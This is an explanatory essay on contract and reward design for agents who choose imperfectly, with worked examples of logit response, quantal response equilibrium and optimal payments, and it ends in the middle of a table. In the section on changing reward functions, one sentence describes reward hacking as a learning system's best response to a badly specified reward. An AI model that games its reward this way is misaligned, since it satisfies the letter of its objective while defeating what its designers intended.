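# Designing incentives and rewards for agents who choose imperfectly

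## What is incentive design, and what does it assume about the agent?

Incentive design is the study of how one party can influence another's choices by changing the rewards for those choices. For example, an employer writes a bonus scheme, a teacher decides how much homework counts towards the final grade, a navigation app offers coupons to drivers who try a quieter road, or an engineer writes the reward function that a learning program will maximise. In each case, the designer first sets the payments, rewards or information, and the agent then considers its own payoff when choosing an action. Economists, control theorists and computer scientists all study this problem, using different names for the same two roles (principal and agent, leader and follower, sender and receiver).

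Most of the classical theory makes the strong assumption that the agent always finds and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. This makes good designs easy to define and often easy to compute. An awkward consequence is that the best design often leaves the agent nearly indifferent about which action he takes.

### Paying for outcomes

The usual starting point is the hidden-action model, which *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains for readers from outside economics. The agent chooses one of several actions. Each action has a cost to him and leads to the possible outcomes with known probabilities. The designer gains from good outcomes, but she sees only the outcome, not the action, so she cannot pay for effort directly. She can instead write a contract that sets a payment for each outcome.

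If an action produces outcomes with expected value R, earns the agent an expected payment T and has cost c, the agent's expected payoff is T − c and the designer's is R − T. These add up to R − c, which doesn't depend on the payment, so a contract can increase the total only by changing which action the agent picks. If the action stays the same, the contract only affects how the total is divided.

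The model has two further conditions. The first is commitment: the designer announces the contract before the agent acts and cannot go back on it. Without commitment, the designer would keep the money after a success, and an agent who foresaw this would not work. The second is limited liability, which means that payments run only from the designer to the agent. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018), a paper on how much designers lose by using plain payment rules, explains that this condition rules out trivial solutions in which nobody would need a contract. Economists who allow negative payments usually get the same effect by assuming that the agent dislikes risk.

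Suppose an agent can work or shirk. Working costs him 2 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Shirking costs him nothing and succeeds with probability 0.4. Success is worth 20 to the designer and failure is worth nothing. She pays him t if he succeeds and nothing if he fails.

The agent's expected payoff is 0.8t − 2 if he works and 0.4t if he shirks. Working is at least as good for him when 0.8t − 2 ≥ 0.4t, that is, when

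t ≥ 2 / (0.8 − 0.4) = 5.

The designer does best by paying t = 5, which gives her an expected profit of 0.8 × (20 − 5) = 12. If she pays nothing, the agent shirks and she makes 0.4 × 20 = 8. If she pays between 0 and 5, he still shirks, and she has to pay him whenever he succeeds by luck. Paying more than 5 gets her the same work for more money.

The designer loses nothing by paying zero on failure, which *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) describes as well known for any project that can only succeed or fail. A shirker fails with probability 0.6 and a worker with probability 0.2, so money paid on failure is worth three times as much to the shirker. For each unit paid on failure, the designer would have to add a unit to the payment on success to keep the agent working.

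Limited liability, the rule against negative payments, costs the designer 2 in this example. At t = 5, the agent's expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2. Suppose the designer could instead pay him 3 for a success and fine him 2 for a failure. The difference between the two payments would still be 5, so he would still be willing to work, but his expected payoff would fall to zero and her profit would rise by 2 to 14, the entire surplus.

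The same method works with more actions but takes more steps. Dütting and colleagues credit the characterisation behind it to the economists Grossman and Hart (1983). For each action, the designer finds the cheapest contract under which that action pays the agent at least as much as every alternative. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. She then compares the results and picks the action that leaves her with the most.

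### Changing a reward function

Payment for outcomes suits an agent who makes one choice. When the agent makes a sequence of choices, researchers usually model the situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The designer then influences the agent by changing the reward function. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the designer adds non-negative bonuses to chosen states, and their total may not exceed a fixed budget. In one application, a network defender plants decoy machines to make the wrong targets attractive to an intruder. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses finer-grained incentives, with the designer offering each of several agents a side payment for taking a given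 action in a given state.

Reward design of this kind resembles contract design, but Wu and colleagues point out that it typically involves no hidden action and no private information on the agent's side. The designer is limited by her budget. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) uses the same set-up, and in its model the bonus does not come out of the designer's own payoff. She has a fixed sum to distribute and wants to get the best behaviour she can with it.

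With both instruments, the designer commits first and the agent responds, which makes the interaction a Stackelberg game. The agent's best response is an action, or in an MDP a policy, that gives him the highest expected payoff under the incentives the designer has announced. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats a reward function given to a learning agent as a designer's commitment, and the optimal policy as the best response to it. On that reading, reward hacking, where a system earns high reward in a way nobody intended, is a best response to a badly specified commitment.

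### Why the best payment leaves the agent indifferent

At t = 5 the worker's expected payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2 and the shirker's is 0.4 × 5 = 2. The two are equal because making the agent strictly prefer working would cost the designer money. For the agent to prefer working by a margin g, she must pay 5 + 2.5g on success, which lowers her expected profit by 2g. An agent who always picks the best action needs no such margin, so the designer lowers the payment until the agent is indifferent between working and shirking.

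| Payment on success | What the agent does | Designer's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | shirks | 8.00 |
| 4.99 | shirks | 6.00 |
| 5 | indifferent | 12.00 if he works, 6.00 if he shirks |
| 5.01 | works | 11.99 |
| 5.10 | works | 11.92 |
| 6 | works | 11.20 |

The optimal contract leaves the agent indifferent between working and shirking. It is worth 12 to the principal if he works but only 6 if he shirks, which is less than she would have made by paying nothing.

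Richer examples also leave the agent indifferent between options that the designer values differently. In an example from Dütting and colleagues, three actions cost the agent 0, 1 and 2, and the best contract pays 3 for the most valuable outcome and nothing otherwise. Under this contract, the agent gets exactly 0.5 from either of the two costlier actions, while the designer gets 3.5 from one and 2.5 from the other. In a routing example by Ben-Porat and colleagues, the agent's favourite path is worth 8 to him and 2 to the designer, and another path is worth 7 to him and 3.5 to her. She spends her entire budget of 1 on the second path, which makes both paths worth 8 to him, and the solution assumes he takes the one she prefers. Ben-Porat and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a real restriction on the model.

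The employer's best contract does not always leave the agent indifferent between working and shirking. If success were worth 8 to her instead of 20, inducing work would bring her 0.8 × (8 − 5) = 2.4, while paying nothing would bring her 0.4 × 8 = 3.2. She would pay nothing, and the agent would prefer shirking by a margin of 2. Ties appear when the designer pays the agent to do something he would not otherwise have done, which describes most of the cases where incentive design is useful.

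### Who breaks the tie?

If the optimal scheme leaves the agent indifferent between actions, the theorist has to specify which one he chooses. Under the optimistic convention, he chooses whichever is best for the designer, and the solution is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the pessimistic convention, he chooses whichever is worst for her, and the solution, if one exists, is called a weak Stackelberg equilibrium. Contract theorists and game theorists nearly always use the optimistic convention.

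One reason is that the pessimistic problem may have no solution. Suppose the agent shirks whenever he is indifferent. Then a payment of 5 earns the designer only 6, so she has to offer more than 5. But whatever she offers above 5, she could halve the excess and he would still work. Her profit can get arbitrarily close to 12 but never reach it, because there is no smallest number greater than 5.

Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, gives an even simpler example. The designer picks a number x to minimize |x| + y, where the agent sets y to 0 if x is negative, to 1 if x is positive, and to anything from 0 to 1 if x is exactly zero. An optimistic designer picks zero and expects a total of zero. A pessimistic one wants to be just below zero, but she has no best choice because a number slightly closer to zero is always better. This happens because the agent's response jumps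 at zero. As *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026) notes, pessimistic problems can lack a solution even when the designer chooses from a closed and bounded set and all the payoff functions are continuous. Theorists therefore use the supremum, the payoff level that she can approach as closely as she likes. Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, finds that in games where each side also weighs risk, an optimistic equilibrium always exists but a pessimistic one may not.

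The usual defence of optimism is that it makes almost no difference to the designer's payoff. If she pays 5.01 instead of 5, the agent strictly prefers to work, and she gives up only 0.008. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) generalises this argument to finite games in which the designer can commit to a randomised strategy. For generic payoffs, meaning all but specially constructed cases, the optimistic and pessimistic values coincide. In the work-or-shirk example both values are 12, which the optimist reaches exactly and the pessimist can approach as closely as she likes.

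The defence works only if the designer is free to make the small adjustment, and she may not be. In the routing example, the whole budget is already on the second path, so she can create a tie but has nothing left to break it. Wu and colleagues show that in MDPs, even in quite ordinary cases, there may be no permissible set of bonuses that makes the wanted behaviour the only best response.

Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, found the problem in models that are used in practice to schedule guards and patrols. The designer is a defender who commits to a random patrol schedule, and the agent is an attacker who observes the probabilities and picks a target. Ties are common in these games because an efficient schedule does not waste cover on a target the attacker already finds unattractive. In their example, one patrol unit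 must follow fixed schedules that can each cover several targets, and the optimistic solution predicts a payoff of −1/3 for the defender. But she cannot make the attacker strictly prefer the target she wants him to choose, because any small change in the schedule makes some other target more attractive. Near that solution she can secure at best −2/3, while a quite different schedule would guarantee her a payoff as close as she likes to −1/2. The optimistic calculation therefore overstates her payoff and leads her to the wrong schedule.

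Even where the values coincide, the optimal commitment itself can be fragile. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that in finite games with randomly drawn payoffs, the optimistic optimum is unique with probability one, and is either a single action or a randomisation over two or more actions. If it is a single action, the agent's best response is also unique, but if it is a randomisation, the agent always has another best response that leaves the designer strictly worse off. A designer who fine-tunes probabilities is therefore in the same position as the employer who fine-tunes t. She can move slightly away from the point where the agent is indifferent, as von Stengel and Zamir's result allows, but if she stays too close to it, an agent who gives up a little of his own payoff can still do her serious harm.

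The work-or-shirk example shows how lopsided that harm is. At a payment of 5.01, an agent who mistakenly shirks loses 0.004, while the designer loses almost 6. The designer can also make the mistake. If she believes working costs him 2 but it really costs 2.1, he needs 5.25 to make it worthwhile. He shirks at her offer of 5, and she earns 6 when she could have earned 11.8. If the true cost were 1.9 instead, she would overpay and lose only 0.2. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) lists several ordinary reasons an agent's response may fall short of the best one: the designer misjudges him, he cannot work out the best action, or he misreads the contract.

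If an agent who never errs is indifferent between two actions, paying him an extra 0.01 for one of them is enough to make him choose it. The same payment has little effect on an agent who overlooks small differences, and perhaps even less on one whose choices are noisy at any payment, as in the logit response, where better actions are more likely to be chosen but never certain. How much should the designer pay, and for what, if the agent errs slightly, or if he errs often?

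## How can an imperfect chooser be modelled?

To predict what an error-prone agent will do, the designer needs a rule that turns his payoffs into choices and leaves room for mistakes. The rule that researchers use most often is the logit response. If action i gives the agent an expected payoff of uᵢ, he chooses it with probability

P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λuⱼ),

where the sum runs over all his actions and λ, the precision, sets how sharply his choices follow his payoffs. At λ = 0 he picks at random. As λ grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

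With two actions, only the difference between the payoffs matters. If the payoff from working is higher than the payoff from shirking by d, the agent works with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−λd)). In the work-or-shirk example, d = 0.4t − 2, where t is the payment on success, so a payment of 7.5 makes working better by 1, while a payment of 5.01 makes it better by only 0.004.

| Precision λ | Chance of working at 5.01 | Chance of working at 7.5 |
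|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.05% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 50.1% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 50.5% | 99.3% |

An agent who never errs would work every time at both payments. A logit agent's chance of working rises smoothly with the payment and passes 50% at t = 5.

### Where the formula comes from

Psychologists were the first to study imperfect choice. A person asked which of two lights is brighter is almost always right when the difference is large, but guesses more randomly as the lights become alike. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) traces models of probabilistic choice back to such observations and to the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work on them. In one such model, the observer perceives each light's true brightness plus a random shock and names the light that seems brighter.

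The same idea applies to payoffs. The agent behaves as if action i were worth uᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random shock, and takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and each follows a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/λ (a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly the logit ones. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2025) cites the economist Daniel McFadden for this result.

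For two actions the proof takes a few lines. Set λ = 1 and let action 1 be ahead by d. If the shock to action 1 is x, action 1 wins whenever the other shock is below x + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−x)e^(−d)). The density of x is e^(−x)exp(−e^(−x)). Multiplying these two expressions, substituting z = e^(−x) and integrating over all possible shocks gives

∫₀^∞ exp(−z(1 + e^(−d))) dz = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

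The standard deviation of each shock is about 1.28/λ. When λ = 1 and the payment is 7.5, this is larger than the advantage of 1 that the agent is trying to detect, which helps explain why he chooses wrongly 27% of the time.

Whether the agent is making a mistake depends on what the shocks are. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) says a shock may be an error in calculating the expected payoff, or something the agent cares about that the researcher left out. The difference should matter to a designer, although the agent's choices look the same in both cases. If the shocks are miscalculations, an agent who shirks at 7.5 loses 1, and a clearer contract might help him. If they are tastes, perhaps a dislike of the job that comes and goes, he is choosing correctly and no explanation will change his mind.

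The second derivation has no shocks. The agent chooses his probabilities deliberately, to maximise his expected payoff plus a reward for keeping his choices spread out:

Σ pᵢuᵢ + τ × (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The bracket is the entropy of the agent's choices, which is zero if he always takes the same action and largest if he picks uniformly. When expected payoff plus τ times entropy is at its maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another brings no gain, so uᵢ − τ ln pᵢ is equal for all actions. That makes pᵢ proportional to exp(uᵢ/τ), which is the logit response with λ = 1/τ. At a payment of 7.5, working is worth 4 to the agent and shirking 3. With τ = 1, the sum is 4 if he always works, 3.5 + 0.69 = 4.19 if he tosses a coin, and 3.73 + 0.58 = 4.31, the highest possible, if he works 73.1% of the time.

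One can read the entropy term as the effort an agent saves by not settling firmly on the best action. Engineers also add such terms to learning programs. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, do so for several programs that learn to act together from estimated payoffs. Under exact equilibrium play, a tiny error in an estimate can make behaviour jump, but Gonzales and colleagues prove that behaviour changes at most in proportion to the error when the programs both have an entropy term and are averse to risk.

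Matějka and McKay (2015) derive a close relative of the logit formula from the cost of paying attention. Their agent, whom they call rationally inattentive, starts with prior beliefs about the payoffs and can learn more, at a cost proportional to the information he takes in. His best strategy is

P(i) = qᵢ exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where qᵢ is how often he takes action i on average, across all the situations he thinks he might be in. Plain logit starts from a uniform baseline, and this version starts from one that reflects what the agent expected. If effort has rarely paid in his experience and his baseline for working is 0.2, then at a payment of 7.5 and τ = 1 he works 40% of the time. With a baseline of 0.8 he works 92% of the time. The designer can't treat the baseline as a constant, because a lasting change of contract changes what the agent expects. And if he has come to regard an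 action as never worth considering, its baseline is zero and he will miss it even on the day it pays handsomely.

### Precision depends on the unit of payment

In the logit formula, λ always multiplies a payoff, so multiplying every payoff by k has the same effect as multiplying λ by k. A precision of 1 with payoffs in dollars is the same as a precision of 0.01 with payoffs in cents, so "λ = 1" is meaningless without a unit. If the designer doubles the payment in the example from 7.5 to 15 and the agent's cost of working also doubles, from 2 to 4, the advantage of working rises from 1 to 2, and an agent with λ = 1 works 88% of the time instead of 73%.

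Only the differences between payoffs affect the agent's choices, so adding the same amount to every payoff does not change how likely he is to choose each option. Goeree and colleagues show that this holds for every model in which the agent adds random shocks to his payoffs, whatever the distribution of the shocks. A flat salary therefore does not make such an agent more careful.

### When agents respond to each other's mistakes

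Unlike a worker alone with his contract, a worker who shares a project has to consider his colleague's errors. Suppose two workers each receive 6 if both work and nothing otherwise, and working still lowers a worker's payoff by 2. If his colleague works with probability q, working changes his expected payoff by 6q − 2.

If λ = 1 and each worker first expects the other to work half the time, working is better by 1, so each works with probability 73%. If each then expects the other to work 73% of the time, working is better by 2.39, and the probability rises to 92%. Repeating the calculation raises the probability to 98%, where it stays, because workers who expect each other to work 98% of the time do work 98% of the time.

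In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player responds noisily to the others' true choice probabilities. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) define this equilibrium as a fixed point and prove that one exists. They also show that as logit noise shrinks to zero, the QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which each player best-responds to the others. They find that in all but special games, this process selects one Nash equilibrium even if there are several.

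Noise can remove an equilibrium. In the shared project, two perfect choosers could get stuck with both shirking, since working alone costs 2 and earns nothing. At λ = 1, even a worker who expects no help works 12% of the time, which gives his colleague a reason to work more often. The only remaining equilibrium is the one where both work 98% of the time.

Allowing for players' errors can greatly change the predicted outcome. In the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim compensation for lost luggage. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and the lower claimant gets a small reward at the other's expense. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim the minimum. Goeree and colleagues report that, for some reward sizes, almost everyone claims close to the maximum in the logit equilibrium. In *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998), McKelvey and Palfrey extended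 quantal response equilibrium to games with several moves, where players have to allow for their own later errors as well as other people's.

### Other ways of getting it wrong

A quantal responder knows what he wants and what others will do, but sometimes makes mistakes when choosing. In other models, the mistakes have a different source.

The designer may prefer to limit the size of the mistake without specifying its probability. A δ-optimal response is any action whose payoff to the agent is within δ of the best one. Wu and colleagues describe an agent who responds this way as choosing a near-optimal action deterministically, whereas a quantal responder chooses at random. At a payment of 7.5, an agent with δ = 0.5 always works, because shirking would lower his payoff by 1. An agent with δ = 1.5 may do either, and the model doesn't give the designer a probability for each action. A cautious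 designer therefore plans for the worst action that δ allows, and a later section sets out what she can then guarantee.

Level-k models describe agents who make mistakes about how others will choose. A level-0 agent chooses without thinking, usually uniformly at random. A level-1 agent best-responds to level 0, a level-2 agent to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model, each agent best-responds to a mixture of all the levels below his own. In the shared project, a level-1 worker expects his colleague to work half the time, so with a bonus of 6 he works, and so do workers at every higher level. If the bonus is 3, he expects 1.5 for an effort that costs 2, so he shirks, and workers at every higher level shirk too, although both workers would gain if both worked. For a lone worker with a contract, every level above 0 best-responds, so these models add little to the basic hidden-action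 problem.

Noise and limited strategic reasoning can occur together. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) treats the cognitive hierarchy as a special case of a model in which noisy players underestimate how well others respond to payoffs. In the paper's experiments, players' choices were noisy but responded to payoffs. In some games, players also differed in precision and underestimated each other.

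An agent with limited planning depth adds up the rewards of the next h steps and ignores the rest. If he looks three steps ahead and the bonus arrives after ten, making the bonus larger has no effect on his choice, but moving it to within three steps might have a large effect.

An agent with a systematic bias picks the best action according to mistaken payoffs. Suppose the worker in the original example believes that effort succeeds with probability 0.7, when the true probability is 0.8. He will work only if the payment is at least 2 / (0.7 − 0.4) = 6.67. At a payment of 6 he shirks every time, even though working would leave him better off by 0.4. A noisy agent with correct beliefs would work more often than not at that payment.

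Attitudes to risk can have a similar effect. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes agents who score each action by a weighted average of its worst, best and mean payoffs, then apply the logit formula to the scores. At a payment of 7.5, working has a mean payoff 1 higher than shirking, but its best and worst payoffs are both 2 lower because effort lowers the worker's payoff by that amount. An agent who puts more than a third of the weight on the extremes will therefore shirk more often than he works.

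| Model | What the designer must know | What errors the agent can make |
|---|---|---|
| Logit response | Payoffs, λ, and the full list of actions | Any action, with costly ones exponentially rarer |
| Rational inattention | The agent's prior beliefs and his cost of attention | Errors that lean towards what he usually does |
| δ-optimal response | Payoffs and δ | Any mistake that costs him at most δ, however often |
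| Level-k and cognitive hierarchy | The share of agents at each level, and how level 0 behaves | Wrong predictions of what others will do |
| Limited planning depth | How many steps ahead he looks | Neglect of everything beyond that horizon |
| Systematic bias | The form and size of the distortion | The same mistake every time |

### Could any behaviour refute quantal response?

QRE fits laboratory behaviour well in auctions, bargaining, coordination games and the traveller's dilemma, often much better than Nash equilibrium does. But Haile and colleagues proved that in any finite game, any choice probabilities that give every action some chance are a QRE for some distribution of shocks. This holds even if the shocks must be independent of each other, provided their distributions can differ between actions, or if they must all have the same distribution, provided they can be correlated. A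 good fit in a single game, however many times people play it, is therefore no evidence for QRE unless the researcher restricted the shocks beforehand.

An example from Goeree and colleagues shows how the trick works. Suppose one option is worth 1 and another 2, and the researcher wants the agent to pick the worse one 90% of the time. She leaves the better option's payoff unchanged and adds a random shock to the worse option's payoff, equal to 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, as the theory requires, but 90% of the time it makes the worse option appear to be worth 3, which is more than the better option's 2. She can produce any other percentage in the same way.

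Goeree and colleagues, responding to an earlier draft by Haile and colleagues, therefore restricted the response rule directly. They call a quantal response regular if it meets four conditions. Continuity means that choice probabilities change continuously with payoffs, and interiority means that every action has a positive probability. Responsiveness means that an action becomes more likely when its own payoff rises and the other payoffs stay the same. Monotonicity means that actions with higher payoffs are more likely than actions with lower ones. The rigged example violates monotonicity. Logit meets all four conditions, as does any rule whose shocks are independent draws from the same well-behaved distribution.

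Regularity still leaves a lot of freedom within a single game. According to Sandomirskiy and colleagues, Goeree and Louis later showed that its testable content in that setting reduces to a version of the monotonicity condition. Suppose the designer offers 7.5 and sees 73% of her agents work. Logit with λ = 1 fits perfectly, but logit with λ = 0.41 would have fitted just as well if 60% had worked. She can test logit only by changing the payment. At a payment of 10, working is better by 2, and λ = 1 predicts that 88% will work. If the true figure is 75% or 98%, logit with a constant λ is wrong.

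Haile and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, which keep the distribution of shocks the same across related games or limit how it can vary. Logit also makes sharper predictions when there are more than two actions, because one number then has to fit several frequencies. If the payoffs are 0, 1 and 2, the ratio of the best action's probability to the middle one's must equal the ratio of the middle one's to the worst's. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed shocks in 2003, using a lopsided version of matching pennies, where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. They had to add risk aversion to fit the data. Such failures are more informative than the good fits, because they come from assumptions that the data could contradict.

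### Why logit and not some other rule?

Many rules are regular, and economists have often chosen logit because it is easy to calculate. Sandomirskiy and colleagues offer a better reason. They require that an action with a higher expected payoff is never less likely than one with a lower payoff. They also require "bracketing": when players face two unrelated games whose payoffs add up, the theory's predictions must include them playing each game as they would alone. If the theory also treats all players alike, these requirements leave only Nash equilibria or logit QRE with a single λ.

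The core of the proof is short. Consider three separate choices in which the right answer is worth x, y and x + y more than the wrong one. An agent who gets the first two right and the third wrong earns x + y. So does an agent who gets only the third right. Once they have ruled out Nash play, the authors show that equal payoffs must have equal probabilities. Write odds(x) for the chance of choosing right divided by the chance of choosing wrong. The equality then becomes

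odds(x) × odds(y) = odds(x + y),

and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are exponentials, which give the logit formula. With λ = 1, the odds of working are 2.72 to 1 when working is better by 1, and 7.39 to 1, the square of 2.72, when it is better by 2. If the shocks follow the normal distribution instead of the Gumbel, the rule is regular but breaks the bracketing requirement.

Bracketing is a modest requirement, since it allows other predictions alongside the separate ones, and Sandomirskiy and colleagues cite an experiment in which most subjects treated combined games separately even when this cost them money. But their axioms also imply that λ stays the same from game to game, and they acknowledge that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rejected this in experiments in 2000. The argument therefore supports the shape of the logit curve, but gives a designer little reason to trust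 that a λ measured under one contract will hold under a very different one.

### The problem of duplicate actions

In the logit formula, the odds between two actions depend only on their own payoffs. Luce took this property, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as an axiom and derived the formula from it. Oddly, the property makes predictions depend on how the designer lists the actions. At a payment of 7.5 and λ = 1, the formula predicts that the worker works 73% of the time. If the designer splits shirking into napping and reading the news, the prediction falls to e / (e + 2), or 58%, even though the worker's situation hasn't changed.

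Long sequences of choices make the problem worse. Ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 possible plans. If one plan is worth 1 more than each of the others, a logit agent with λ = 1 who chooses among whole plans chooses it only 0.3% of the time. A designer has to decide what counts as a separate action before using the formula, and that decision can matter as much as λ.

Under rational inattention, exact copies of an option split the baseline probability that the original had, so a worker who gains a second, equivalent way to shirk works as often as before.

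Gui and Taşkesen instead drop the assumption that the shocks are independent, because an agent sees only the payoff of the action he took. A shopkeeper who tries one price a week can learn how much profit varies at each price, but not whether a good week for one price would also have been a good week for another. In their model, the agent knows how widely each action's shock varies and optimistically assumes the pattern of correlation that makes his best option look as good as possible on average. If the shocks have exponential distributions, the agent's choices follow the logit model even without independence. If the shocks are uniform, he never takes poor actions.

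They test both rules on a traveller who values the train at 1 and each of several identical buses at 0.9. The figures below follow from their formulas, with λ = 1 for logit and shocks of width 1 for the uniform case.

| Number of identical buses | Chance of train, logit | Chance of train, uniform shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 10.9% |

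Under logit, adding enough copies of the bus drives the train's share to zero. With uniform shocks, the share never falls below 10%. That is an improvement, but the share still falls from 55%, where it would stay if the traveller saw that the buses were all the same. These numbers are predictions for an invented example. Dropping independence doesn't have to bring back the problem that Haile and colleagues found, though. Gui and Taşkesen prove that their model can fit any behaviour if the researcher chooses the agent's beliefs freely, but that some behaviour contradicts it once she fixes the distribution of each action's shock.

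The distribution assumed for the shocks also matters when there are only two actions and no copies. With uniform shocks of width 1, the chance of working rises in a straight line from 50% when the agent is indifferent to 100% when working is better by 1. In the work-or-shirk example, this agent stops shirking altogether at a payment of 7.5, whereas a logit agent still has some chance of shirking at any payment.

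## How does the best payment change when the agent chooses noisily?

The designer's best offer to an agent who never errs is a payment of 5 on success. A logit agent offered the same payment works only half the time, whatever his precision. The project then succeeds with probability 0.6, and the designer earns 0.6 × (20 − 5) = 9 instead of 12. She can earn more than 9 by changing the payment.

If P is the agent's probability of working at payment t, the project succeeds with probability 0.8P + 0.4(1 − P) = 0.4 + 0.4P. The designer's expected profit is therefore

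(0.4 + 0.4P)(20 − t), where P = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(0.4t − 2))).

Raising the payment slightly has two effects. The agent works more often, with P rising by 0.4λP(1 − P) per unit of payment. Each extra bit of effort raises the chance of success by 0.4 as much, and a success leaves the designer with 20 − t. But she also pays the increase on every success, including those that would have happened anyway. The best positive payment balances the two:

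0.16λP(1 − P)(20 − t) = 0.4(1 + P).

The left side is the gain from extra effort, and the right side is the increase in the wage bill. The figures below come from solving for t at several precisions and comparing each result with paying nothing.

| Precision λ | Best payment | Chance of working | Designer's profit | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 5.0 | 100% | 12.0 | 2.0 |
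| 20 | 5.5 | 98% | 11.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 92% | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 79% | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 50% | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 27% | 10.2 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 12.0 | −1.0 |

At λ = 20 the agent rarely misses a difference of 0.2, so a premium of 0.5 over the classical payment is enough to make him work almost every time. Without that premium, the designer would lose about 2.5 in profit, while paying 6 instead of 5.5 would cost her only 0.3. As λ falls, the agent needs a larger difference to notice it reliably, so the premium grows, peaking at about 1.65 when λ is slightly above 2. The agent gains from this because the extra pay exceeds what his mistakes cost him.

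### When the designer gives up on incentives

More noise also makes each unit of payment less effective. At λ = 1 and a payment of 5, paying one more unit would increase the chance of working by about 10 percentage points and the chance of success by 4. The higher chance of success is worth 0.04 × 15 = 0.6 to the designer. The extra unit also costs her 0.6, because the project succeeds 60% of the time, so she has no reason to pay more. At λ = 0.5, the extra unit would bring in only 0.3 and still cost 0.6.

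Lowering the payment to 4 or 3 doesn't help at λ = 0.5 either. After dividing both sides of the condition by 0.4, the left side is 0.4λP(1 − P)(20 − t), which is at most 2λ, and the right side is 1 + P, which is always above 1. So at any precision λ of 0.5 or less, every positive payment costs more than it brings in.

The designer stops paying earlier than that, and abruptly. At λ = 1 she earns 9.00 by paying 5 and 8.95 by paying nothing, with slightly lower profits in between. When λ falls to about 0.97, the best payment drops from about 4.8 to zero. A small error in estimating λ could therefore lead her to choose a very different contract, although near the switching point the mistake would cost her very little.

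The designer's profit rises again at the bottom of the table because a very noisy agent often works by mistake. If she paid nothing, an agent who never errs would always shirk, and she would earn 8. At λ = 0.5 he works unpaid 27% of the time, which raises her profit to 10.2. At λ = 0 he works half the time, and she earns as much as she would from a perfect chooser. In general, extra precision makes the agent more likely to choose whichever option is better for him. This helps the designer if she pays more than 5, when working is better for him, and hurts her if she pays less, when shirking is better. The worst agent for her has λ = 1, because he is too noisy to motivate without high pay but still precise enough to shirk most of the time when unpaid.

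The designer can profitably pay a noisier agent when success is worth more. If success were worth 100 instead of 20, her best offer to the agent with λ = 0.5 would be 14.7, nearly three times what a perfect chooser would need. That offer would earn her about 64, compared with 51 if she paid nothing.

### Would he accept the contract?

The agent with λ = 0.5 loses 0.54 on average under the designer's best contract, because he is paid nothing and sometimes bears the cost of working. Contract theorists normally prevent such losses with a participation constraint, also called individual rationality, which requires the contract to give the agent at least as much in expectation as he would get by refusing it. Bacchiocchi and colleagues set the payoff from refusing at zero.

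In the work-or-shirk example, an agent who never errs always meets this constraint. He can shirk at no cost, and the payment can't be negative, so he never has to accept less than zero. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026), which studies an agent who plans with a possibly wrong model of his surroundings, assumes participation for a similar reason. At each step the agent can terminate, which pays nothing and costs nothing. This option protects an agent who always does what he thinks is best, but a noisy agent may fail to terminate when he should.

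Whether a noisy agent accepts a contract depends on what causes the noise and on whether he expects it. If he miscalculates and knows that he does, he values the unpaid contract at −0.54 and refuses. If he doesn't know it, he expects to shirk and get zero, so a token fee will persuade him to sign, and he then loses money on average.

If the noise comes from the cost of attention, the agent must also count that cost when he values the contract. In *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026), as in Matějka and McKay's model, he bears a cost for moving away from his default choice probabilities. His highest expected payoff after that cost is (1/λ) ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(λ × payoff) over his actions, weighted by the default. With an even default between working and shirking, λ = 0.5 and no payment, Z is 0.68 and the contract is worth −0.76 to him. He loses 0.54 from working unpaid and 0.22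 from the attention he uses to avoid it.

If the shocks are genuine tastes, he works on the days when he feels like it and benefits from having the choice. Including the shocks, which each average zero, his expected payoff is 2 ln(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.63, so he would accept an unpaid job if refusing were worth zero.

| What the noise is | Value of the unpaid contract to him | Payment on success he needs | Designer's profit |
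|---|---|---|---|
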